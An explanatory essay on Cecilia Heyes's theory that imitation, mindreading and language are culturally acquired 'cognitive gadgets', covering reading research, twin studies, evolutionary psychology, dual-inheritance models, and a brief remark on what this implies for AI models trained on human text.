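# Cognitive gadgets: culturally built mechanisms of mind, and what they suggest about AI models trained on human culture

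## Genes, individual learning and culture as sources of mental abilities

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, introduced the term "cognitive gadgets" for mental mechanisms that she believes people acquire from their culture, much as they acquire its customs and tools. She applies it to imitation, language and mindreading (the ascription of beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself or others). Many psychologists think these abilities are genetically inherited. The disagreement is a recent part of the long debate over nature and nurture. It now also concerns AI language models, because they learn from text that humans wrote.

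### Reading as the agreed case

The two sides come closest to agreement on reading. Heyes points out in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019) that writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. That is too short a time for natural selection to have produced genes specialised for reading. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring add in *The reading brain* (2026) that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so most people's ancestors could not read until then.

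Skilled readers nevertheless have mechanisms dedicated to print. They can pronounce an invented word such as "lerm", which requires knowing how letters map onto sounds. They can also pronounce "yacht", which requires knowing the whole word because its spelling breaks the usual mappings. These abilities can fail separately. People with phonological dyslexia read familiar words but struggle with invented ones, while people with surface dyslexia sound out "yacht" as though its spelling were regular.

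Brain imaging provides a second kind of evidence. In literate adults, whatever script they use, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds more strongly to written words than to other images. For *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten French six-year-olds about every two months, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, while the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. Before school, the scans showed regions that responded more strongly to faces, houses, bodies or tools, but none that responded more strongly to words. Within two to four months of starting school, the word area was present in the group as a whole and clearly detectable in eight of the ten children, at the same place as in adults.

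Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist who co-wrote that study, has a hypothesis for why reading, a skill that nobody evolved to have, settles in the same spot in everyone. Under this hypothesis, which he calls neuronal recycling, a cultural skill uses brain tissue that evolved for other purposes and happens to suit the new one. According to Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, this patch is suitable because it favours the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, belongs to a pathway that recognises shapes across changes in appearance, and connects directly to language areas. Ghuman and colleagues cite evidence that some of these connections exist in infants and in children who cannot yet read. They suggest that the connections evolved for naming objects and matching lip movements to speech sounds, tasks that resemble turning letters into words.

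The original hypothesis also predicted that learning to read would weaken the processing of faces or objects, because words would take over cortex that would otherwise do that work. The French scans did not support this. The patches that came to respond most to words had earlier responded weakly to tools, and they continued to respond to tools afterwards. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that a new category takes up weakly specialised cortex and leaves established responses largely unchanged. The sample was only ten children, though the study compared each child's scans over time.

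Researchers dispute how much such scans prove. The neuroscientists Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised two objections in a commentary printed with Heyes's précis. First, simple forms of learning unrelated to culture also strengthen brain responses over wide areas, and nobody takes this as proof of a new mental mechanism. Second, the word area also responds to images that contain no words. Anyone who concludes from activity there that a person is processing language is making a reverse inference. This is an argument from an active brain region back to a particular mental process, and it fails if several processes can activate the region.

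Electrical stimulation avoids part of the second objection because it shows what happens when the region stops working normally. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, tested a 38-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of her epilepsy. When a weak current reached one site at the edge of the word area, she could no longer read single words at a glance and had to spell them out letter by letter. She could still name objects, read numbers, write to dictation and match pictures by meaning. This is one patient, and her object naming was already below normal, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region merely responds to anything visual.

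The first objection stands, because neither scans nor stimulation can settle whether learning to read assembles a new mechanism or tunes an old one. Researchers also still disagree about the details of the visual word form area. Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, note a continuing debate over whether the area encodes the look of text or reflects the task of reading. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Specialization of the Visual Word Form Area During Word Reading*, describe the roles and origins of its subregions as controversial. Heyes replies that such critics confuse hardware with software. Her claim is about what the mind computes, such as the conversion of script into speech, and does not depend on one patch of cortex doing one job.

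Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies social learning in animals, suggests in the same set of commentaries that humans may owe their talent for reading print to a long history of hunting, in which trackers read abstract signs in the dirt. He concedes that nobody can test this. Heyes replies that she never thought culture alone produced literacy or any other gadget. Both sides can accept that humans inherit brains that can learn to read, but not a mechanism specialised for reading.

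### Specialised and inborn are different properties

Psychologists often use the word "module" for a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem. Such a mechanism need not be inborn, though many psychologists have assumed that it must be. A mechanism may handle one kind of problem or any content, and either type may be inborn or acquired, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Specialisation or capacity mainly inherited through genes | Mainly acquired through learning |
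|---|---|---|
| Handles one kind of problem | Newborns' tendency to look at face-like patterns | Skilled reading |
| Handles any kind of content | Associative learning (linking events that occur together) | A memory technique that works on any list |

The top right-hand cell holds the acquired module. The best-known treatment of this possibility is *Beyond Modularity* (1992) by Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a British developmental psychologist. In her account, infants start with modest biases towards certain kinds of input, and with experience some of their processing gradually becomes more specialised, faster and more self-contained. On her view a module can be the result of development, so finding one in an adult is little evidence of what was there at birth. Heyes cites her for the claim that modules are acquired.

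Evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind as a set of adaptations to ancestral life, have long argued that if a mental ability is specialised, it is genetically inherited. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, lists the signs they rely on, including a predictable course of development, a fixed place in the brain, and injuries that damage one ability and spare another. Skilled reading shows all of these signs in a literate society, yet no gene specifies it. The signs are therefore evidence only that an ability is specialised, and an argument that it is genetically inherited needs a further premise.

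Reading shows that learning can produce a specialised mechanism, but not that imitation or language arises in the same way. One obvious difference is that children need years of deliberate instruction to read, while they seem to pick up speech without lessons. In a reply to another group of commentators, Heyes questions whether literacy really is more laborious to acquire than imitation, speech or mindreading. Infants do spend most of their waking hours for several years with people who talk to them.

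### Nature, nurture and culture as sources of information

The usual opposition between nature and nurture has no good place for reading. An alphabet reaches a child through experience, like anything else that the child learns, but it also comes down from earlier generations, as genes do. Heyes therefore distinguishes three sources of the information that shapes a developing mind:

- nature is genetically inherited information;
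- nurture is information that the developing child gets from direct interaction with the environment;
- culture is information inherited through social interaction.

A child can discover alone that wet stones are slippery, which is an example of nurture. Learning which sound goes with which letter requires culture, because the letters themselves do not reveal the convention. Cultural inheritance in this sense need not involve copying. A teacher's demonstrations, corrections and encouragement gradually shape the pupil's own reading mechanism until it resembles the teacher's.

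Every human ability has more than one source, but Heyes argues that researchers can still study what each source contributes. Some critics think the question makes no sense. Heyes compares it to baking. Every cake needs both flour and heat, but a cook can learn what each one does by adding flour or by comparing cakes baked at different temperatures. Her test is how much information a child's surroundings contain. If they contain too little to explain the mechanism that develops, which researchers call the poverty of the stimulus, the missing information presumably came through the genes. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the classic argument of this kind when he claimed that children master grammatical rules they could not have worked out from the speech around them. The opposite case, in which the surroundings contain at least enough information, is called the wealth of the stimulus.

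Wealth of the stimulus is evidence that an ability is learned, but it doesn't show which kind of learning is involved. Heyes looks for nurture where an ability varies with features of the child's present surroundings that the child could learn about alone or through forms of social learning that many animals share. She looks for culture where an ability varies with longer-term features that may be absent while a given child is growing up, or that only specialised cultural learning, such as teaching or language, can convey.

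One weakness of the test is that judging a stimulus poor or rich requires assumptions about the learner, because a powerful learning process may extract information that a simpler one cannot. Another is that a rich stimulus shows only that learning could have produced the ability. A child might have ample evidence and still rely on an inherited mechanism that makes little use of it.

### How researchers try to separate the sources

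Training studies come closest to testing directly what an experience contributes to a mental ability. Researchers give one group the experience, withhold it from a comparable group, and measure the difference. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, did this with children of about five who could not yet read. They randomly assigned the children to lessons in letters and their sounds or to spoken-language lessons without any text, for three hours a day over ten days. Only the letter group got better at naming letters and sounding out invented syllables. Magnetic recordings of brain activity showed that responses in the area that comes to specialize in written words also changed differently in the two groups, at least when responses to words were compared with responses to cars.

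Much of the difference between the groups came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group, and the letter group did not yet show a clear preference for words. Stronger responses to words also did not go with weaker responses to faces or cars, which competition for cortex would require. However, Yeatman and colleagues cite other work in which word regions expanded into limb regions over several years of schooling. Random assignment makes the study good evidence that instruction can change the brain, but no training study can show by itself that children normally depend on the experience it tests.

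For most abilities, researchers cannot withhold the relevant experience, so they compare people who already differ in it. Adults who never learned to read lack the specialised response to letter strings, and among those who did learn, the response is stronger in faster readers. Whole societies can be compared in the same way. If an ability appears later, or takes a different form, where children get different cultural input, culture probably contributes to it. These comparisons can mislead when a third factor influences both the experience and the ability. In an example from Heyes, children whose parents talk more about thoughts and feelings may be better mindreaders, but a child's language skill could explain both the conversations and the test scores.

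Researchers can compare species to test whether an ability appears in animals without human culture, and whether it correlates with general learning ability. These comparisons can mislead because natural selection can produce similar abilities separately in two species, and an observer may then wrongly attribute those abilities to general learning.

Twin studies aim at the genetic contribution directly. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree. The correlation between identical twins on some test then equals the genetic share of the variation plus the share due to the common environment. For fraternal twins it equals half the genetic share plus the same environmental share. Subtracting one from the other leaves half the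 genetic share, and doubling the result gives the formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

heritability = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

If scores correlate at 0.70 in identical twins and 0.45 in fraternal twins, heritability is twice the difference, or 0.50. The twins' shared environment accounts for 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 of the variation, and the remaining 0.30 reflects measurement error and experiences the twins do not share.

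The assumption about shared environments may be false. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formula counts the effect as genetic. Heritability is also a property of a population rather than of an ability. For example, if genes and environment each contribute 50 units of variation in reading scores in a population where every child goes to school, heritability is 0.50. If half the children stopped going to school, the environmental part might rise to 150 units, and heritability would then fall to 50 out of 200, or 0.25, with no change in anyone's genes.

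The third weakness, and the most serious for the question of origins, is that heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people, whereas the debate over gadgets is about what builds an ability that nearly everyone has. Reading scores can be heritable although no one inherits a reading mechanism, and Gerrans notes that the genes associated with reading also matter for other capacities. Low heritability can mislead too. Eva Jablonka, Simona Ginsburg and Daniel Dor, in another commentary on Heyes's précis, argue that strong selection for an ability may leave little genetic variation that shows in behaviour. Identical twins would then be no more alike than fraternal twins, even though genes matter a great deal. Heyes accepts that twin studies have limited value here and that all of these methods are fallible, and she trusts findings on which different methods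 converge.

The first question is where the mechanisms that set human minds apart come from, and in particular whether imitation, mindreading and language originate in the same way as reading. The second is what the answer implies for AI models trained on human text. Gerrans calls such models quintessentially domain-general, since they learn by predicting text on every subject, and he expects the dispute over inborn mechanisms to continue partly as a dispute about these models. If a model acquired a specialised mechanism by predicting text, that would show that the text contains enough information for one kind of learner to acquire it. It would not settle whether children learn in the same way, or whether a model picks up anything like human motives along with human words.

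## The view that genes equip humans to learn from one another

Nobody inherits a mechanism specialised for reading, but many researchers think that natural selection acting on genes shaped the mechanisms children use to take in their culture, including imitation, mindreading and language. Two schools hold versions of this view. Evolutionary psychologists argue that people inherit many specialised mechanisms, which generate culture as well as absorb it. Dual-inheritance theorists argue that people inherit through both genes and culture, and that the growth of culture favoured genes for learning from others. Heyes takes her focus on how the mind works from evolutionary psychology and her emphasis on social learning from dual-inheritance theory, but she rejects their shared belief that genetic evolution built the mechanisms that set human minds apart.

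### Many mechanisms for many tasks

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote the best-known statement of evolutionary psychology, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They opposed the assumption, which they found throughout the social sciences, that infants start with a general ability to learn and that society supplies nearly everything else in their minds.

They start from the tasks people had to perform to survive and raise children before agriculture, such as avoiding predators, choosing food and mates, recognising faces and learning the local language. The features that make a food nutritious are unlike those that make someone a good mate, so a mechanism well suited to one choice would serve the other badly. A specialised mechanism can also have lasting facts about its task built in, so its owner need not learn them through mistakes that might be fatal. Tooby and Cosmides even argue that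 a purely general learner could not have survived at all.

An individual has no way to learn some of these facts. Children of close relatives have a higher risk of disease, but a person choosing a partner cannot see this in advance, and a single family has too few births to reveal the pattern. Over thousands of generations, natural selection can still favour people who respond to a cue they can see. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck hypothesised that the cue is having grown up together, and that this dulls later sexual interest. Such a mechanism depends on the experience of growing up with someone, but not on anyone learning that inbreeding is harmful.

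Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mind full of specialised mechanisms can still produce behaviour as varied as growing rice and flying aircraft, because each additional mechanism lets it solve a further range of problems. They write that what is special about the human mind is "not that it gave up 'instinct' in ..." but that it acquired more instincts. They accept that people also have general abilities, but think these build on the specialised ones. For example, they argue that specialised mechanisms for interpreting other people's behaviour give humans a basis for imitating it.

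### Evoked and transmitted culture

Critics have often objected that if everyone inherited the same mechanisms, societies would be more alike than they are. Tooby and Cosmides answer with a thought experiment in which aliens replace every person on Earth with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs and has a clock, a device that tracks its position, and a circuit that picks a song based on the place, date and time. All the jukeboxes in Rio play one song while all those in Beijing play another. A jukebox carried from Rio to Beijing would switch to the Beijing song and appear to have adopted the local custom, although the jukeboxes learn nothing from one another.

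Tooby and Cosmides use the term evoked culture for similarities that arise because people with the same inherited mechanisms face the same conditions. Hunter-gatherers' attitudes to sharing food may be an example. Sharing makes more sense for foods whose supply depends on luck, such as large game, than for foods that anyone can gather by working. Groups that live on different foods might therefore hold different attitudes without having learned them from their elders. Transmitted culture passes from person to person. They prefer to call it epidemiological, because "transmission" suggests that the source plays the active role. They think the learner is more active, since a child sees only what people do and say and has to reconstruct the beliefs and rules behind it. Evocation and transmission can also work together. For example, a drought may change the mood of a whole group, which helps some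 ideas spread and causes people to drop others.

This distinction complicates the use of cross-cultural evidence. Different surroundings can draw different behaviour from the same inherited mechanism, so a difference between two societies does not show that people learned it. To show that an ability is a cognitive gadget, researchers have to tie the difference to what people teach or show their children, not merely to where they live.

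The jukebox is a poor model of real culture, however, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves call it unrealistically extreme. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, defend the general approach but list what the jukebox leaves out. Experiences such as learning to read change the mechanisms themselves. One person's behaviour becomes part of the next person's surroundings, so small accidents can make similar communities develop differently. Inventions such as writing change the problems that later generations face. Nettle and Heintz also doubt that any custom is purely evoked or purely transmitted. In their view, a child learns Swahili rather than Mandarin because of the people around her, but the speech she hears also triggers mechanisms for communication that every child has.

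Evolutionary psychologists disagree about how directly genes equip people for culture. Tooby and Cosmides point out that knowledge of what works in a particular place is hard to discover but easy to share. They think natural selection therefore favoured specialised adaptations for reconstructing what other people know, and that language and teaching evolved alongside these adaptations. Nettle and Heintz conclude that there is no particular mechanism "for" social learning. They argue that people learn from others by examining a finished shelter, watching an archer or listening to an explanation, and that each of these relies on abilities with wider uses, such as understanding cause and effect or other people's goals.

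### Specialised does not mean rigid

Critics often interpret evolutionary psychology through the work of Jerry Fodor, a philosopher whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) made the idea of modules famous. Fodor's modules were typically fast and automatic, and had little access to information in the rest of the mind. He applied the idea mainly to perception and doubted that reasoning worked this way. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban objected that evolutionary psychologists had never adopted these criteria. They follow the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defines a module by the operations it performs on information. Pinker compares a module to an internet search engine, which does a specialised job but has access to the whole internet.

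On this definition a module need not be automatic. Barrett and Kurzban cite experiments on how people sort others into groups. Many psychologists had concluded that people always register race, but the experiments weakened this tendency under some conditions. The proposed explanation was that people have an evolved mechanism for tracking who is allied with whom, which uses race only when race seems to indicate alliances.

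A module can also handle things that no ancestor ever met. A mechanism for recognising faces regularly deals with new ones, and Barrett and Kurzban suggest that letters may activate an older mechanism for identifying objects, much as in Dehaene's hypothesis of neuronal recycling. They add that natural selection shapes how a mechanism develops, including how it uses experience, without fixing every detail of the result. They compare this with the seams between the bones of the skull. Everyone has these seams, but their exact shape varies with how each skull grew.

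According to Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, some critics found this reply evasive. The critics say that if a module is just a part of the mind with a function, then the claim that minds consist of modules is banal, and evolutionary psychologists have changed what they mean by the word. Pietraszewski and Wertz answer that evolutionary psychologists always meant functional specialisation. They argue that Fodor was describing processes outside the control of a central self, whereas evolutionary psychologists break the self down into mechanisms too. They recommend dropping the word "module".

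The defence answers the charge of rigidity, but its definition of a module also fits skilled reading. Barrett and Kurzban add the condition that modules evolved because of their effects on ancestors' survival and reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides list theory of mind and grammar acquisition as modules, but specialisation alone cannot show that these abilities meet that condition.

### Culture as a second system of inheritance

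Dual-inheritance theory borrows its mathematics from population genetics. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treated culture as information that people acquire from one another, and calculated how common each cultural variant would become over time, as geneticists do with genes. Culture can change much faster than genes because people can drop one practice and take up another within a lifetime.

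Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, illustrates the value of such information in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a staple root in parts of the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. People there make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and resting it over several days. A cook who tried a shorter method would find that it removed the bitter taste and caused no immediate illness, but the harm from small doses builds up slowly, so following the tradition is safer than trusting one's own judgement. This example is relevant to the argument from inbreeding because it shows that a tradition, like a gene, can preserve the solution to a problem that individuals cannot easily detect.

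Dual-inheritance theorists derive a feedback loop from such cases. Once useful traditions exist, people who are good at learning from others gain more from them. If genes contribute to that skill, those genes spread. Better learners can then maintain more complicated traditions, which makes the skill more valuable still. Richerson and Boyd, quoted in Scott-Phillips (2022), *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, describe "brains that have been shaped by natural selection to learn and manage culture". Culture has changed human genes in other respects. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but many adults in populations with a long history of dairying have gene variants that preserve it. This makes the loop plausible, but it is not evidence that culture has changed the mind in the same way.

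Copying is not always useful, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 with a simple model of a changing environment. Copiers spread while they are rare, but as they become common they increasingly copy one another's outdated information. Their advantage disappears, and the population ends up no better off than it was without them. Dual-inheritance theorists reply that people copy selectively. A learner who prefers to copy successful or respected people, or the majority, is more likely to learn something useful. Henrich and others regard such preferences as psychological adaptations.

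Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, gives a different account of the crucial genetic change. In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, Stanford (2019) says Tomasello thinks that genes give children the ability to share intentions, perceptions and other mental states with others, and that this ability makes cultural evolution possible. Around their first birthday, for example, infants point at things just to get an adult to look too. On Tomasello's view, an infant and an adult who knowingly attend to the same thing already have the common ground that language requires. Stanford notes that some psychologists strongly dispute whether this ability has to come before language.

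Boyd also argues that history independently influences what people do. Stanford reports that Boyd relies on research reconstructing the family trees of cultures, which shows that many customs follow descent even where present conditions seem to favour something else. If local conditions simply evoked customs, peoples in similar surroundings would behave alike whatever their ancestry. The finding is therefore evidence against a purely evoked culture, which Tooby and Cosmides never proposed, but it does not show what mechanism people use to learn their customs.

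The two schools also disagree about how critical learners are, and researchers have not settled the matter. Dual-inheritance theorists often assume that people copy fairly faithfully and use simple cues to decide whom to copy. Nettle and Heintz think people judge both the speaker and the content of what they hear, an ability known as epistemic vigilance. If people rely on simple cues, false information from a prestigious source should spread easily, whereas if they are vigilant, it should spread mainly when it is intuitively compelling or convenient.

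### A model of conformity

Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist transmission illustrates what this kind of theory can explain and what it leaves open. Suppose 60% of people follow a custom. A learner who copies one person at random has a 60% chance of adopting it. In the model, a conformist is a learner whose chance is higher than that.

Suppose also that the custom has only one alternative, and that each learner observes three people chosen at random. If all three agree, the learner does as they do. If two follow the custom, the learner adopts it with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is the strength of conformity. If only one does, the probability is (1 − D)/3. When D is 0, the learner in effect copies one of the three at random, and when D is 1, the learner always sides with the majority.

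Let p be the proportion of people who follow the custom now, and p′ the proportion in the next generation. Multiplying each probability by the chance of meeting such a trio, and adding the results, gives

p′ = p³ + p²(1 − p)(2 + D) + p(1 − p)²(1 − D)

which simplifies to

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone follows the same custom. The factor 2p − 1 is positive for a majority custom, which spreads, and negative for a minority custom, which declines. With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the change is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so p′ = 0.6144. After ten generations, the custom reaches about 83% of the population. A custom that started at 40% would fall to 38.56% in one generation and keep declining. Conformity can therefore make people within each group more alike while keeping neighbouring groups different, even if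 neither group's custom is better.

The equation leaves the origin of D open. Genes might give people everywhere the same tendency to conform. Children might instead discover that majorities are usually right, or their parents might teach them to fit in. Heyes favours learned origins for many rules of this kind. D also need not describe any individual. A population in which everyone has a D of 0.3 changes exactly like one in which 30% of people always side with the majority and the other 70% copy at random. In each of these cases p′ is 0.6144.

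To tell the possibilities apart, researchers would have to study the learners as well as the spread of the custom. They could test, for instance, whether people who grew up among unreliable majorities conform less. That result would not by itself rule out an inherited mechanism, since such a mechanism might adjust to local conditions.

Biologists use the term "behavioural gambit" for modelling behaviour while ignoring the mechanism that produces it, on the assumption that the mechanism's details will not affect the answer. This assumption is safe for calculating p′, because only the value of D matters. It can fail when circumstances change, because an inherited tendency and a learned one may respond differently. The gambit also cannot help answer questions about the mechanism itself. Some researchers adopt it openly. Scott-Phillips quotes a statement that the literature on social learning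 strategies has been "explicit from the outset in disavowing any commitment to mechanism". Heyes opposes the gambit, and Nettle and Heintz also complain that dual-inheritance theory treats transmission as a black box.

### The cultural brain hypothesis

Assumptions about inheritance matter more when a model concerns genetic evolution. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed that brains grew larger because selection favoured the ability to store and manage information, whether animals learned it alone or from others. In their simulations, the size of an individual's brain limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. A larger brain raises the risk of death, while more knowledge lowers it. Individuals learn by themselves or from others, and offspring inherit their parents' brain size and reliance on social learning, with small random changes.

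In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, knowledge, brain size and social learning increased together in a runaway process under some conditions. This required accurate transmission, an environment rich enough to reward more knowledge, and ancestors who were already good at learning alone. The model predicts links between brain size, group size and the length of childhood, and Muthukrishna and colleagues cite comparisons across species that fit these predictions.

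The simulations show how culture could have driven the growth of the human brain, but they cannot show that people inherit a specialised ability to learn from others, because they are built on the assumption that reliance on social learning is a genetic trait. A larger brain might also have spread because it improved learning of every kind. Heyes could accept that explanation, since she thinks genetic evolution expanded human capacities for general learning and self-control.

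### How much of the evidence tests for a genetic adaptation

Scott-Phillips doubts that the usual evidence shows whether humans have genetic adaptations to culture. He distinguishes the function a trait evolved to serve from the effects it happens to have. People pass on many diseases, for example, but human bodies did not evolve to spread them. Similarly, people might pass on culture as a side effect of abilities that evolved for dealing with a few companions at a time.

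Scott-Phillips sorts much of the supporting research into three groups. Mathematical models show when social learning is beneficial. Experiments show that adults copy in roughly the ways the models assume. Other experiments show that young children readily copy actions with no visible purpose, such as tapping a box before opening it. He accepts that this work shows how readily people acquire culture, but he objects that most of it measures behaviour, which more general social abilities would also produce.

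In his view, better evidence would include an account of what information a mechanism takes in, what it does with that information and what comes out. It would also show that this process suits a recurrent problem that mattered to our ancestors, and that the mechanism appears on a predictable schedule in different societies. Evidence of good design is not enough, as literacy shows.

The most precise proposal Scott-Phillips finds is natural pedagogy, the theory of psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely that infants have a genetic adaptation for being taught. When an adult makes eye contact and speaks in the sing-song voice people use with babies, infants tend to treat what follows as generally useful knowledge. Scott-Phillips points out that children copy odd actions only when an adult performs them in a communicative way. Anyone who assumes that people have a reason for drawing attention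 to something would do the same. To show that infants have an adaptation for culture, researchers would have to find them behaving in ways that ordinary communication doesn't predict.

Scott-Phillips also has some evidence for his own view. If minds had adapted to information that travels through large populations, people should give several reports less weight when they all come from one original source. Experiments suggest that people are not very sensitive to whether reports share a source. This finding fits a mind that evolved for small groups, but it is not decisive, because natural selection often produces flawed adaptations.

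His standard of proof also has a weakness, because a culturally acquired mechanism could appear on schedule in every society if children everywhere had similar experiences. He allows that better evidence for cultural adaptations may emerge. His criticism does not favour cognitive gadgets either, because his alternative relies on an evolved human capacity for open, intentional communication. On his account, genes still equip people to learn from one another by equipping them to communicate.

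## Heyes's account: general learning builds specialised mechanisms from culture

Heyes agrees that genes prepare children to learn from other people, but she thinks the preparation is modest and doesn't favour any one ability. In her view, humans start life with much the same mental equipment as chimpanzees, apart from some changes to temperament, attention and general learning power. She calls these inherited changes "Small Ordinary", and she calls the mechanisms that children build with their help, such as mindreading and language, "Big Special".

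### The genetic starter kit

Heyes calls the inherited equipment the genetic starter kit. It includes social tolerance, meaning low aggression towards other humans. Her evidence for this includes the archaeological finding that human skulls have become more feminine in shape over the past 200,000 years. Research on domesticated animals links similar changes to tameness, so she infers that natural selection reduced the activity of male hormones because calmer people started and provoked fewer fights.

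Humans also seem unusually motivated to seek social rewards. Infants enjoy events that their own actions bring about, such as an adult smiling back at them, and Heyes thinks this tendency is inborn and stronger in humans than in our primate ancestors. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, point out that rats and some young birds also like company that responds to them, so humans differ at most in degree. These changes in temperament help a child learn indirectly, by giving it access to many people besides its mother and a reason to act and think in whatever ways those people reward.

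Inherited biases in attention then direct the child towards these people. Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down. They also suck harder on a dummy to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch. The evidence for an inherited bias is stronger for faces than for voices, because babies can hear speech in the womb and might have learned to prefer it before birth.

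Babies' interest in faces becomes more selective over the following months. At about three months they prefer human faces to those of other primates, and at four months they prefer faces that look straight at them. Between six and twelve months they become more likely to follow an adult's gaze if the adult has first made eye contact. Some researchers think a series of genetic adaptations produces these changes. Heyes argues that the changes could all develop from the newborn's simple preference for faces through reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. If babies see smiles more often after eye contact than after an averted gaze, they will learn to look for eye contact. If a shift of gaze after eye contact usually leads to something interesting, they will learn to follow it.

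Reinforcement learning is one form of associative learning, which researchers have found in every group of animals they have tested. Heyes sees no evidence that its basic operation changed during human evolution. She thinks humans probably form associations faster than other apes, learn more of them at once and tie them more readily to particular situations.

The last part of the kit is executive function, the ability to hold back impulses, keep information in mind and switch between tasks. Heyes accepts that upbringing explains much of the human advantage in executive function. Her main evidence that genes also contribute comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is closely involved in executive control. It is disproportionately large in humans compared with chimpanzees and has more connections to older parts of the brain. This evidence is indirect, because we can't tell from the size of a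 brain region what the extra tissue does.

In a commentary on Heyes's précis, the psychologists Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argue that executive functions are gadgets too. Heyes considers imitation learned partly because training can change it and because it does not transfer well to new circumstances, and they apply the same tests to executive functions. People normally prefer repeating a task to switching, but rewarding them for switching weakens this preference. "Brain training" exercises rarely improve performance on other tasks. Executive functions are partly heritable, but Braem and Hommel suggest that the relevant genes may affect the brain's dopamine system, which also supports associative learning. If so, the inherited differences might be in learning rather than in executive functions themselves.

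Heyes replied that she now finds this plausible. Her one reservation is that wild animals also have executive functions, and she wonders where they would get enough of the right social interaction to develop them. If Braem and Hommel are right, the starter kit is even smaller than she first proposed. But she doesn't seem to have settled on this, since Brandl and colleagues still included expanded executive control in the kit four years later.

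### Grist and mills

Heyes explains what culture adds to this kit with a metaphor borrowed from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Beliefs, skills and other contents of thought are grist, the grain that goes into a mill, and the mechanisms that process them are mills. Everyone agrees that culture supplies grist, such as recipes and religious beliefs, but Heyes claims that it also builds mills. Learning to read, for example, gives a child a mechanism that works on any text in a familiar script, whereas learning a poem adds only grist.

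Because Heyes defines mechanisms by what they compute, researchers can tell variants apart in a principled way. One reading mechanism might pronounce only regularly spelled words, while another can also pronounce irregular ones such as "yacht". Beliefs and customs are harder to separate. It is not obvious, for example, whether eating spicy food is one custom or several.

Edward Baggs, Vicente Raja and Michael Anderson, who also commented on the précis, think the distinction doesn't hold. When people write out a long division, the marks on paper are products of thought, but they also help do the calculation. Heyes answers that psychologists can just as well describe the marks as input to a mechanism in the head, and she cannot see what new experiments the alternative would suggest. She admits the metaphor is imperfect, because a mill turns grain into flour, whereas a mind turns beliefs into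 more beliefs.

### How people pass on a mechanism

Heyes thinks that cognitive mechanisms undergo Darwinian selection, in which variants arise, some spread more than others, and inheritance preserves the successful ones. This is a stronger sense of "cultural evolution" than some others, in which the term means only that customs change over time, or that these changes add up as people learn from one another. Because her account involves inheritance, it has to explain who passes a mechanism to whom, and how.

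Cultural inheritance can be vertical (from parents to children), oblique (from other adults to children) or horizontal (between people of the same generation). Heyes expects people to inherit most mechanisms by all three routes, at different ages. She suggests that children in Western societies first learn about thoughts and feelings from their parents and other adults, and later develop their mindreading mainly with people of their own generation, as they talk about one another's motives and mistakes.

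Field studies confirm that the routes vary, although these studies track skills and information rather than mechanisms. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* describes two-hour observations of children in two Ethiopian societies. Children of the Nyangatom, herders with an age-based hierarchy, were more likely to learn from parents and other adults than were children of the Koygu, hunter-gatherers who are more egalitarian. Within a single society, the route can also depend on what people are learning. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society* reports that among the BaYaka, a foraging people in Central Africa, foraging skills passed mainly from older to younger people, while news about where to find food travelled in both directions.

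Heyes argues that children inherit other gadgets the way they inherit reading, through gradual shaping rather than anything like the copying of DNA. Conversation, storytelling and shared reminiscence teach children to represent mental states. Face-to-face games and synchronised drills link the sight of an action to the feel of performing it, and on her theory this link makes imitation possible. She sees no reason to think gradual shaping works less well than copying. If schools could implant a "reading chip" in every child, children would inherit literacy more like they inherit eye colour, but not necessarily more reliably.

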